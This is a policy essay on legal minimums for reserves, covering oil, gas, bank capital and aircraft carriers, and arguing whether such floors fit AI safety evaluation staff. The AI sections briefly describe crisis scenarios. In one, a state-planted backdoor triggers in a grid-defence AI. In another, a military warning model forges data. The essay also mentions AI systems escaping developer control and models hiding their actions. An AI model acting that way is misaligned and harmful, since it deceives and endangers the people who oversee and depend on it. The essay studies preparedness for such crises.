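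A bank may be unable to use part of its buffer because a second rule requires it to hold the same capital. Suppose this rule, based on the bank's total assets regardless of risk, requires the same bank to hold €6 billion. The bank can then use only €1 billion of its €2.5 billion buffer without breaking that rule. Leitner, Dvorak and colleagues, in *How usable are capital buffers?*, studied this overlap in the euro area from 2016 to 2022 and found that it partly constrained banks' use of their buffers. They expect this to continue under the current rules, especially for the largest international banks. Anyone designing a reserve should therefore check whether another law requires the same units to stay where they are.

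The finding about temporary cuts suggests that regulators could publicly lower the requirement for every bank at once, so that no single bank looks weak for using the freed capital. The requirement has to be high enough in ordinary times to leave room for a cut. According to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024), the committee has since reviewed how countries set up this kind of releasable buffer.

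### Who decides on a release

The simplest rule is to release the reserve when the price rises above a set level. New Zealand gets more than half of its electricity from dams and can run short in dry years. After two such years in the early 2000s, the government paid for a 155 MW diesel power station at Whirinaki and kept it as a reserve. Its power was offered to the wholesale market only above a high set price, so nobody had to meet to decide when to release it, and no minister could order the plant to run because an election was close.

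But a price trigger can discourage private reserves, much as a price cap discouraged the oil trader described earlier. Suppose the trigger is $200 per MWh. While the reserve has output to spare, the market price won't rise much above $200. A private diesel plant that costs $100,000 a year per megawatt and burns $180 of fuel per MWh would have to run 5,000 hours a year at that price to break even, which a reserve plant never does. At $1,000 per MWh, it would need only 122 hours. New Zealand eventually gave up the scheme and sold its reserve plant. A higher trigger would have displaced less private investment, but customers would have paid more before the reserve helped them.

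A price trigger also needs a market price, and there isn't one for soldiers or vaccines in a crisis. Most reserves therefore depend on someone's judgement. In the United States, the president can order oil out of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve after finding a severe interruption in energy supply. This is quick, but the president who makes the finding benefits from lower fuel prices, while a successor may have to deal with the emptier reserve. Presidents of different parties ordered the two largest releases, in 2022 and 2026, both years with congressional elections. A war had also disrupted oil supplies each time, so it's hard to tell how much the elections mattered.

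IEA members decide together when to release oil. Oil trades on a world market, so a barrel released by one country lowers the price for all of them, and each is better off if the others go first. Deciding together reduces the temptation to wait. Under the founding treaty, emergency measures also start if members lose at least 7 per cent of their oil supply, unless a large majority of them votes to stop the measures. Members have never used this trigger and have relied on more flexible joint decisions.

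A collective vote can be quick, as it was in 2026. The war in Iran began on 28 February and closed most of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Gulf. Member governments met on 10 March, and the next day all 32 agreed to release 400 million barrels, according to the IEA (2026). Japan, which depends heavily on Middle Eastern oil, did not wait for the vote. Ada Derana's *IEA agrees to release 400 million barrels of oil* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, quotes the Japanese prime minister as saying that her country would "take the lead" without an official decision. The vote thus coordinates the members without preventing any of them from acting alone.

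### The 2026 oil release

The March decision was the sixth joint release since the IEA began and by far the largest. Even so, its 400 million barrels would replace only 20 days of the flow through the strait, which was about 20 million barrels a day in 2025. Exports had fallen to less than a tenth of their earlier level. Some oil could take other routes, but energy analysts warned before the decision that members couldn't release oil fast enough to offset the loss.

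The pledges came to 426 million barrels. According to the IEA's country list (2026), 280 million were to come from public stocks and 119 million from stocks that companies hold under government obligation. The remaining 28 million or so were extra production promised by Canada and Mexico, not oil from a reserve. The United States pledged 172.2 million barrels and Japan 79.8 million.

A government can sell oil it owns, but if it requires firms to hold the stocks, it lowers that requirement instead, as a bank regulator lowers a capital requirement. Firms are then free to sell the difference. Britain made its whole contribution of 14 million barrels this way. But a firm that expects prices to rise further may prefer to keep its oil, so lowering the requirement by 14 million barrels may put less than that on the market.

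The IEA left the timing to each member. Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026) reports that the American share was to start the following week and take about 120 days. That works out to 1.4 million barrels a day, ending in July. Members had released about 164 million barrels by the time of the IEA's May report, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA: Emergency reserve withdrawals slow* reports that draws on government stocks then fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in May to 750,000 in July, partly because Japan and Korea could get crude more easily again.

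| Date | Total released since March 2026 (million barrels) |
|---|---|
| May report | 164 |
| End of July | 300 |
| 15 October | 330 |
| Early November | 349 |
| End of February 2027 (planned) | 420 |

The October figure comes from The Business Times' *IEA to speed up release of oil stocks* (2026), and the last two from Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026). Members released only about 400,000 barrels a day between the end of July and mid-October. Boursorama also reports that about 37 million barrels were still due from the American reserve in November. On that schedule, a delivery planned for 120 days will take about eleven months.

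Some members were much further behind. By 15 October, Spain had released 3.7 million of the 11.5 million barrels it had pledged. The pledges had no delivery dates, so they were only targets.

### The diesel shortage and the October plan

By autumn the main shortage was diesel. The war had damaged refineries and blocked tankers, and the war in Ukraine had cut Russian fuel exports. The American contribution was all crude oil, which does little for drivers if refineries can't turn it into more diesel. European governments' reserves held more refined products, including large amounts of diesel.

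The American government told Germany and France to draw down their emergency diesel or face a possible ban on American diesel exports, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 countries agree on release of diesel and oil stocks*. On 2 October the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel over four months, with a substantial amount of diesel in the first 20 days. Members also promised not to restrict energy exports to one another.

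Most of this oil had already been pledged in March. Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) reports that JPMorgan analysts concluded the 100 million barrels didn't represent new intervention of that size. About 100 million barrels of the March pledges hadn't yet reached the market, and Germany said it would take part in releasing the volume decided in March. Analysts at Energy Aspects called the G7 plan a political statement meant to avert the export ban.

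On 7 October, IEA members supported a faster release, with priority for diesel, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerated oil reserve release due to tight diesel market* (2026), which relays a Fortune article. The IEA's head, Fatih Birol, wrote to all members, including those that had already met their pledges, to ask whether they could offer more (Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*). On 15 October the Governing Board agreed to release more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible.

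European governments had some reason to be reluctant. Releasing 50 million barrels of diesel, as France had proposed, would have used about 17 per cent of the EU's emergency diesel and heating oil just before winter, to cover about 11 days of consumption. But diesel prices were already at record highs in many markets, and a government that saves its reserve for a worse emergency should be able to say what would count as one.

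The market then changed faster than the release plan. In its November report, the IEA forecast that supply would exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026. North Sea crude fell from $136 a barrel in early October to about $93, according to Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026). Yet members planned to release 71 million barrels by the end of February, including 15 million of diesel, at roughly twice the pace of September and October.

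Releasing the diesel still made sense, since diesel cost 77 per cent more in Europe than before the war. The case for releasing another 37 million barrels of American crude is weaker. It rests on the risk of new attacks on shipping and on low oil stocks on land, which were at their lowest since at least 2016, according to Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* (2026). But low stocks are also a reason to keep the oil in the reserve. The members had agreed on a quantity in March, with no condition for stopping early if the shortage eased.

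IEA governments held about 1.1 billion barrels of public emergency stocks in October, down from more than 1.2 billion in March. More than 200 million of those barrels were diesel. The American reserve fell to 282.7 million barrels in mid-October, its lowest level since 1982, according to Al Bayan's analysis *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* ("Who refills the oil reserves?", 2026).

### Paying for the refill with oil

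A government can refill a reserve by buying oil, but at $90 a barrel, replacing 172 million barrels would cost about $15 billion. The $171 million that Congress provided for this in 2025 would pay for less than 2 million barrels.

The American government plans to refill its reserve another way. It said in March that it would replace the oil with about 200 million barrels within a year "at no cost to the taxpayer", according to Offshore Technology's *IEA nations to release 400 million barrels* (2026). It can do this through exchanges, in which a company borrows oil and returns a larger amount later. HeadTopics' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة تنذر بفائض نفطي وضخ 71 مليون برميل من المخزونات* (2026), an item on a news aggregator, reports that the Department of Energy is due to get back 55 million barrels for the first 45.2 million it lent, or 22 per cent more.

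Companies accept such terms because, in a shortage, oil costs more for immediate delivery than for later delivery. Suppose a barrel costs $110 today and $85 for delivery in a year. A company that borrows 100 barrels can sell them for $11,000 and agree now to buy 120 barrels for next year at $10,200. It returns all 120 and keeps $800, less its costs. The government gets back 20 more barrels than it lent, without paying for them.

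This is probably the best refill rule in the American system, because the contract that releases the oil also requires the company to return it, so Congress doesn't have to find money later. But it works only while oil for immediate delivery costs much more than oil for later delivery. Until the company delivers, the government has a claim on oil rather than oil in a cavern, as with the oil tickets discussed earlier. If another emergency comes before then, the department may have to choose between demanding the oil while supplies are tight and postponing its return.

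The caverns also limit how fast the reserve can be refilled. If it can take in crude at about a sixth of its design release rate of 4.4 million barrels a day, adding 200 million barrels would take at least nine months, and the worn equipment could make it take longer.

### Deadlines for refilling

Without a contract or a deadline, refilling tends to fall behind. After the 2022 release, the American reserve reached a low of about 347 million barrels in the summer of 2023. By the end of 2025 it held 413 million, a gain of about 66 million in two and a half years. That was much less than the 180 million sold in 2022, and the reserve had still not made up the difference when the 2026 emergency began.

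Hungary must rebuild its stocks by June 2027. It pledged 6.1 million barrels of refined products to the IEA release, all from public stocks. Replacing that amount over a year would mean buying about 17,000 barrels a day, which is too little to affect the world price. A deadline gives auditors a date to check and stops a finance ministry from waiting indefinitely for a better price.

The drawback is that Hungary may have to buy when prices are high. If it pays $150 a barrel for products that would cost $100 a year later, replacing 6.1 million barrels costs an extra $305 million. On current forecasts the timing isn't terrible, at least for crude. The IEA expects supply to exceed demand by about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027, so if all members replaced a total of 400 million barrels over the year, they would use less than a third of the surplus. But the forecast is for oil in general, and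 the shortage in 2026 was of diesel.

### The EU's gas storage target

Meeting a refill deadline costs more when many large buyers share it. In June 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU required countries with underground gas storage to fill it to at least 80 per cent by 1 November that year and at least 90 per cent by the same date in later years. Countries with very large storage for their size had a lower requirement.

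Europe met the first deadline comfortably and got through the winter without running out of gas, but it paid heavily. In late August 2022 the European gas price briefly rose above €300 per MWh, more than ten times its usual level before 2021. Russia's cuts to deliveries would have raised prices whatever the EU did. But state-backed buyers, including one in Germany, were filling storage almost regardless of price, and sellers knew the buyers' deadline. It is hard to say how much of the peak came from the deadline.

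The effect was easier to see in early 2025, when gas for summer delivery cost more than gas for the following winter, the reverse of the usual pattern. This was partly because traders expected that countries would have to buy gas before 1 November. Private firms would have lost money on every unit they stored at those prices, so they had little reason to fill the tanks.

The EU can store about 1,100 TWh of gas. Filling the stores from 35 to 90 per cent takes 605 TWh, so if summer gas costs €3 per MWh more than winter gas, whoever fills the stores loses about €1.8 billion before paying for storage. Governments then have to subsidise companies to buy the gas or force them to buy it.

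The EU loosened the rule later in 2025 and extended it to the end of 2027. Countries can now reach 90 per cent at any time between 1 October and 1 December. They can fall short by up to 10 percentage points in difficult market conditions, and the European Commission can allow another five if those conditions persist. The requirement can therefore drop to 75 per cent, and buyers would then purchase about 165 TWh less than under the original rule.

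The two-month window is a clear improvement, because sellers no longer know exactly when the buying has to end. The exemption for difficult markets is harder to judge, because gas is expensive when supplies are uncertain, and countries will therefore be allowed to store less before the winters when they are most likely to need it. The war made this a practical problem in 2026. Liquefied gas from other producers had offset about 70 per cent of the supply lost through the Strait of Hormuz, but the IEA warned that further delays in Gulf exports would affect Europe as it tried to refill its stores.

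Still, this is a fairly careful way to relax a minimum. The law limits how far the requirement can fall and sets when the exemption expires. A government can't lower it to 60 per cent just because it needs the money.

### The American limit that followed the sales down

The American oil reserve shows what happens without such limits. The law lets the president order two main kinds of emergency release. In a severe interruption, the president can release as much as the reserve can deliver, with no minimum level. In a less serious shortage, the president can release up to 30 million barrels over 60 days, but only if the reserve stays above a certain level.

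That level was originally 500 million barrels. Congress later lowered it to 340 million and then, in the infrastructure law of 2021, to 252.4 million. The same law ordered the sale of 87.6 million barrels between 2028 and 2031, which is exactly the size of the last cut. Congress evidently set the new level by subtracting the planned sale from the old one, not by estimating how much oil the country needed for emergencies.

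Earlier laws had ordered oil sales for purposes unrelated to energy. A transport law in 2015 ordered the sale of 66 million barrels to help pay for roads, and a health law in 2016 ordered the sale of 25 million to help pay for medical research. Selling a reserve is an unusually convenient way for legislators to raise money, because they don't have to raise taxes or close programmes, and probably nobody will notice the loss for years.

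The limit mainly prevents a president from using the reserve to soften minor price rises. It does little in a major emergency, as the 2026 release shows. UA.News reports that the reserve could fall to about 243 million barrels once the deliveries are complete. That is below the limit but legal, because the president ordered the release under the power for severe interruptions. But until the reserve is back above the limit, no president can order a limited release for a hurricane that shuts refineries and pipelines for a few weeks, unless the damage is bad enough to count as severe.

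A severe emergency should be able to override the limit, because otherwise the oil below it could never be used, like Goodhart's taxi. The bigger problem is that nothing requires the reserve to be refilled afterwards. The law sets no target size, and the 90-day import obligation doesn't apply to a net exporter. Congress could lower the limit again, to 150 million barrels, without breaching any other rule.

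### Eleven aircraft carriers

American law also sets a minimum number of aircraft carriers. In early 2006, Congress first required the Navy to keep at least 12. The Navy wanted to retire an old ship, and later that year Congress lowered the minimum to 11.

The definition of "operational" makes the minimum easier for the Navy to meet, because a carrier still counts while it is temporarily unavailable for routine or scheduled maintenance. Several of the 11 are in maintenance or training at any time, so the number that can sail at short notice is much smaller.

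The Navy planned to retire another old carrier, *Enterprise*, in 2012, but its replacement, *Gerald R. Ford*, wouldn't be ready until about 2015. Congress therefore passed a waiver in 2009 that let the Navy operate with ten carriers until *Ford* entered service, with no fixed end date. *Ford* didn't enter service until July 2017, so a gap planned for less than three years lasted more than four and a half.

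A waiver was reasonable, because refitting a 50-year-old ship to cover a short gap would have cost a lot for little extra use. The mistake was to tie the waiver's end to a construction project that could be delayed. If the waiver had expired at the end of 2015, the Navy would have had to return to Congress, explain the delay and ask for more time. Congress would almost certainly have agreed, but it would have had to look at the problem again.

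The carrier minimum has held up better than the oil limit because carriers have more political support, and the wording of the law has little to do with it. A carrier employs thousands of people, and members of Congress defend the shipyards and home ports. Nobody's job depends much on whether a cavern in Louisiana holds 60 million barrels or 40 million. A reserve without natural supporters needs more legal protection, though well-defended reserves can also outlive their purpose, as Swiss coffee stocks may have done.

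### Ways to protect a minimum

The most common protection is a ring-fenced fund, which the government can spend only on the reserve. The United States has one for its oil, and the Department of Energy can use the money from emergency sales to buy oil back. This worked only partly after the 2022 release, because at the end of that year Congress took about $10 billion out of the account in exchange for cancelling 140 million barrels of sales it had ordered for later years. The trade wasn't bad for the reserve, since keeping a barrel is as good as buying one, but it shows that a legislature can empty the fund whenever it passes a budget. A fund outside the state budget is somewhat safer, such as the German stockholding association's, which is funded by members' fees.

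Automatic refilling gives better protection because it removes a decision that someone could otherwise postpone. In an oil exchange, the contract requires the borrower to return the oil. For goods that nobody will borrow, a law could require the holder to replace a fixed share of the shortfall each quarter, but let it postpone once or twice if prices are above a stated level. For example, a reserve that has lost 80 units might have to regain at least ten every quarter and could skip no more than two quarters, so it would be full again within two and a half years. Sellers still wouldn't know exactly when the holder would buy.

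Reporting requirements cost little but have less effect. The GAO recommended in 2026 that Congress require long-term plans for the oil reserve on a fixed schedule, and the Department of Energy agreed. A plan wouldn't stop Congress from selling oil, but it would give opponents of a sale an official estimate of how much oil the reserve needs, which they lacked in 2021. The legislature should get the report before it votes on the budget, because the oil may already have been sold if the report arrives six months later.

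A law can require a supermajority, meaning more than a simple majority of votes, to lower a minimum. But in most countries one parliament can't bind the next, so a simple majority could repeal that law. The requirement holds only if it is in a constitution or a treaty. The IEA's 90-day minimum has lasted since 1980, probably partly because changing it requires international agreement, while Congress changed its own oil limit more than once in a few years. The drawback is that a minimum protected in this way is hard to correct when circumstances change. If a country's constitution required a reserve of 500 million barrels and its oil imports fell by half, it would still have to hold the full amount, at a cost of billions of dollars a year.

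When an ordinary law sets the minimum, removing the reward for lowering it may be more useful than making the vote harder. The American sales were attractive because Congress could count the expected proceeds towards the cost of other programmes, even when the oil wouldn't be sold for seven years or more. A budget rule could exclude such proceeds from that count. Congress could still cut the reserve by a simple majority if the country needed less oil, but the cut would provide no money for roads.

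## Whether the argument for legal minimums extends to AI safety work

AI safety capacity is the staff and computing power ("compute") used to find out whether an AI model is dangerous, and to limit the damage if it is. Much of the work is AI evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or after its release. Evaluators might check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it hides its actions from the company that built it. They need compute because a thorough test can involve running the model thousands of times.

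Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have their own safety teams, which can test a model long before outsiders see it. Some governments have institutes for the same purpose. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sometimes test models together before release. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) puts the British institute's funding at roughly ten times the American one's. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute, according to the legal research organisation LawAI (2026). Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

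### The conditions for a floor

Like an oil reserve, AI safety capacity needs a legal minimum only if demand for it is rare and sudden, it is slow to build, a shortage harms outsiders, and someone can measure it. Routine evaluation fails the first condition because a developer knows when it plans to release a model and needs evaluators every time. A law could therefore require the tests instead of reserve capacity.

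Emergencies are different. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a model like that to the public without warning would probably have been legal. After such a release, governments would have needed people who could work out within days what attackers could do with it.

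In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) collected scenarios for four kinds of crisis: biological attacks, cyberattacks, seizures of power, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. They rated whether a government could use each of its possible responses quickly enough, and in the vast majority of cases judged that it couldn't without preparing beforehand. Existing institutions could handle part of the biological and cyber crises, but much less of the other two.

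This was a pilot study, and the researchers treat its results as tentative. They did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 possible responses, rating each at most twice. One result is still useful for designing a legal minimum. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 responses, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could defeat the whole effort. A minimum that counted only total staff could be met despite such a gap.

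The human part of this capacity is also slow to build. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing legal powers takes years. Germany signed a statement supporting such institutes in 2024 but took two years to decide to create its own. Private employers can pay many times a government salary, which slows hiring further. Compute is probably less of a problem, since developers already have chips running and could reassign some of them.

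Developers have reason to hold too little capacity because much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Suppose 20 more evaluators would cost a company $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. They would prevent an expected $25 million of losses a year, so hiring them is worthwhile for society. But if the company would have to pay only a fifth of the damage, hiring them would save it only $5 million a year, which is less than they cost, so it doesn't hire them. Making companies pay for all the damage they cause would also solve this problem, but no company can pay more than it owns.

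Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that moves engineers from safety to products may release its next model sooner. Mengesha and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that pressure to keep up with rivals tends to override voluntary restraint.

Measurement is the weakest part of the case. An inspector can count evaluators and hours of computing time, but it's much harder to tell whether the evaluators would find a danger. Anthropic (2026) admits that evaluation methods often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. More evaluators of the same kind might only produce more ambiguous results.

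### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

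Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, the company will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but protecting models from theft by hostile governments is now a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic's main reason is that the risk depends on every leading developer. It says that if it paused while others continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and less careful companies might take the lead. It also says that its uncertainty about the thresholds made it harder to persuade others to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards. Williams and Freund report another reason, which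 is that a company that must pause once its model crosses a threshold has an incentive not to admit the crossing.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

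This is decent evidence that a company can withdraw a safety promise just before keeping it becomes expensive. It isn't evidence that Anthropic cut its safety staff, and Williams and Freund note that the company hasn't lowered its existing safeguards. They were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic now publishes regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals. They think it could also have committed to "minimum staffing or investment" for those goals, at relatively low cost. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research was closer to such a minimum, because it named an amount.

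A law could solve part of the problem Anthropic describes. If every large developer had to keep the same capacity, none would fall behind a domestic rival by keeping it, although foreign competitors could still gain an advantage. A staffing minimum would also avoid the argument over thresholds, because an inspector can count evaluators without deciding whether a model has become dangerous.

The old policy seems to have changed what Anthropic built. The company says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It put this level of protection into use in May 2025. Anthropic is assessing its own policy, but its account fits the idea that a fixed requirement gets work done that might otherwise wait.

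### Building state capacity early

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI before they know what rules they will need. In their view, AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what dangers it would bring, but they think a technology with major military uses will inevitably come under some government oversight. Competent institutions take years to build, so Winter and Bullock want governments to start now and avoid heavy restrictions on companies in the meantime.

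They propose that governments collect reports from developers, test models, protect whistleblowers and hire more experts than current rules require. They call these extra experts a "deep reserve". They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency.

Some people would spend an almost unlimited amount on AI safety. They think even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless is worth its cost if it might improve the most important invention in history. This is a good argument for having some reserve, but it doesn't show how large the reserve should be. Suppose 100 standby evaluators cost $500,000 each a year, or $50 million in total, and the yearly chance of an emergency is 5 per cent. They are worth the money if they prevent an average of at least $1 billion of losses in each emergency. Each further 100 would have to prevent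 another $1 billion, and at some point they won't, because the earlier evaluators will already have done the most useful work. Evaluators are also scarce, so anyone in the reserve is unavailable for other work.

A critic might worry that a government with many AI experts will look for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because governments could abuse them. This seems a good enough answer in the case of evaluators, since a team that can test a model has no power to ban it.

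Their essay supports public capacity more than a legal minimum. They ask for money, hiring powers and a permanent legal basis for CAISI, but not for a fixed number of staff. The argument for a fixed number comes from experience with other reserves. An institute that has seen no emergency for five years will have trouble defending 100 standby evaluators in a budget debate, just as the managers of the American oil reserve had trouble defending their pumps.

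### Objections to a minimum

**Standby evaluators can do useful work as long as they can stop when an emergency comes.** Paying them only to wait would look wasteful, because evaluators are hard to find and developers release models often. An institute with 60 evaluators might keep 15 on research into new methods and move them to an emergency within a day. The risk is that its director gradually gives them release tests that can't wait, so that none of the 15 are free even though the payroll still lists them as standby.

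A sudden minimum could also just move evaluators between organisations without adding new ones. If ten organisations had to hire 20 evaluators each and only 150 qualified people existed, salaries would rise and some organisations would still fall short. The IEA avoided a similar rush for oil by giving its members more than three years to reach 90 days of stocks. A minimum announced three years ahead would also give people a reason to train as evaluators. Anthropic has argued that broad outside review isn't feasible yet because there are no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to use such organisations would encourage people to create them.

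**Companies can relabel ordinary work as safety.** If a developer with 2,000 engineers had to assign 5 per cent of them to safety, it could give 100 people who fix routine bugs a safety title. The law could reduce this by counting only staff who can do a specific task, such as testing an unfamiliar model for a named danger within ten days, and by letting an outside body set the test. But companies would then train for the test, and valuable research that didn't fit the definition wouldn't count. I think this objection is strong against minimums for developers' own teams, but weaker against a minimum for a government institute, which has no products to move its staff onto.

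**Methods go out of date within months.** Anthropic reports that by the time its longer biological studies finish, more powerful models are already available. Fixed numbers in laws can go out of date just as fast. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and that the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, the legislature would have had to pass another one to fix the threshold. Winter and Bullock therefore prefer to let an agency update such definitions.

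A legal minimum can avoid naming methods, because people can learn new ones. It could instead require a set number of evaluators who have tested a recent model in the past six months. This requirement would also favour standby staff who do real evaluations between emergencies over a separate team that waits for emergencies.

**Companies above the legal minimum may decide it is all they need and cut back to it.** Suppose four developers have 100, 60, 20 and 10 safety staff, and the law requires 40 each. The two smaller teams add 50 people in total. If the two larger teams shrink to 40 each, they lose 80, and the overall total falls from 190 to 160. The total rises only if the larger teams cut fewer than 50 people between them.

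Many IEA members have held far more oil than the treaty requires, so this outcome isn't inevitable. But companies have commercial reasons to store oil. Some of those reasons also apply to safety staff, since a dangerous product can drive away customers. Even a lower total might be an improvement if the worst accidents were most likely at the company with ten people. A legislature could limit the problem by requiring developers to publish their numbers, so that outsiders notice when a large team shrinks.

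**A fixed minimum would burden small companies most.** A team of 20 evaluators that costs $10 million a year takes 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The usual solution is to exempt small companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. For those companies, the same team would cost at most 2 per cent of revenue. However, an exempt small company might still build a dangerous model as training gets cheaper. A government institute that can test anyone's model would reduce some of that risk.

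### What the law requires in late 2026

Most of the new laws concern documents and audits, and a developer can meet such requirements without holding reserve capacity. It could publish every required document and pass its audit in March, yet have nobody free to investigate an emergency in July. There is also a White House accord on AI, but it is voluntary, so it can't create a legal minimum.

The EU AI Act applies to the largest general-purpose models mainly through a Code of Practice. Winter and Bullock describe its central duties as writing a safety framework and reporting on how each model complies with it, sometimes to the European AI Office. Companies that sign the Code also commit to giving the people responsible for risk appropriate staff, money and computing power. This is closer to a capacity requirement, but inspectors have no number to check "appropriate" against.

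New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, reports that the act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's earlier law, SB 53, and creates an office to receive incident reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can also make rules. That could make the act's requirements easier to update than a statute, but whether the office could add a staffing minimum would depend on the powers the legislature gave it.

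California added two laws in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", but there is no minimum number, and no developer has to hire one of these organisations. An earlier version would have created a standing commission for AI standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency. The other law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. Both laws may help the supply of evaluators grow, but the register does not show which auditors are available to take on work.

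Illinois goes furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this as a move from disclosure to verification. From 2028 the auditor must check whether the company complies with the law and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models. Audit firms will therefore look for some of the same people that governments would want on standby.

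The operative sections of the Illinois act set no minimum for staff or compute, for either developers or the state. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. State officials must review the reports, but the act doesn't set a required number of experts or a deadline for the review. Large developers share the cost of administering the law through yearly fees, which gives the state a way to pay for experts.

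A large developer could also set a minimum for itself under the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, which lets the state fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. If a company's framework said it would always keep 50 evaluators, dropping below 50 would be a violation. But the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, while dismissing 50 evaluators who each cost $500,000 a year would save $25 million annually. The company could also avoid the fine by changing the framework first, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

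## A minimum of standby AI evaluation and incident staff

Standby AI staff are people a government could put to work within hours or days of a serious incident involving an AI model. They would reconstruct what the model did, test it quickly for other dangers, advise officials on whether to restrict it, and help the organisations it harmed.

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) outlines seven crises that could create a sudden need for such people in the United States within two to five years. The full text, from the Institute for Law & AI and two partner organisations, follows two of them in detail. In one, a hostile state has hidden a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until someone sends a secret signal, in an AI system that helps protect the power grid. The state sends the signal just as it starts an invasion elsewhere. Grid operators can't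 simply switch the system off, because they would lose automatic detection of attacks. The specialists study the system's logs and look for signs of tampering during its development. They also work out how other operators can check their own systems, and design manual overrides so that engineers can replace the system while the power stays on.

In the other scenario, a military warning system starts raising alert levels without evidence and supports its conclusions with forged data. Investigators find that months of learning from live data have changed the model. The two investigations start similarly, but the first needs experts in power grids and the second in military intelligence. Officials told the researchers that people with world-class knowledge of both AI and another such field are exceedingly rare. Specialists from separate fields can work together instead, but learning each other's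 technical language usually takes longer than a crisis lasts.

### What the American centre has

The obvious place for such a team in the United States is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In late 2025 it had slightly more than 20 staff, with expertise in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity, who already had plenty of routine work. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives its funding as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. For a staff of 20, the American budget comes to $500,000 per person, which has to cover offices, contractors and computing as well as salaries.

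The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has run it since then alongside his own job. The centre also stopped publishing its research on AI models, and in August Congress started asking why.

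In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. If the centre is still about the same size, that is more than a tenth of its staff. A White House official attributed the plan to difficulty coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

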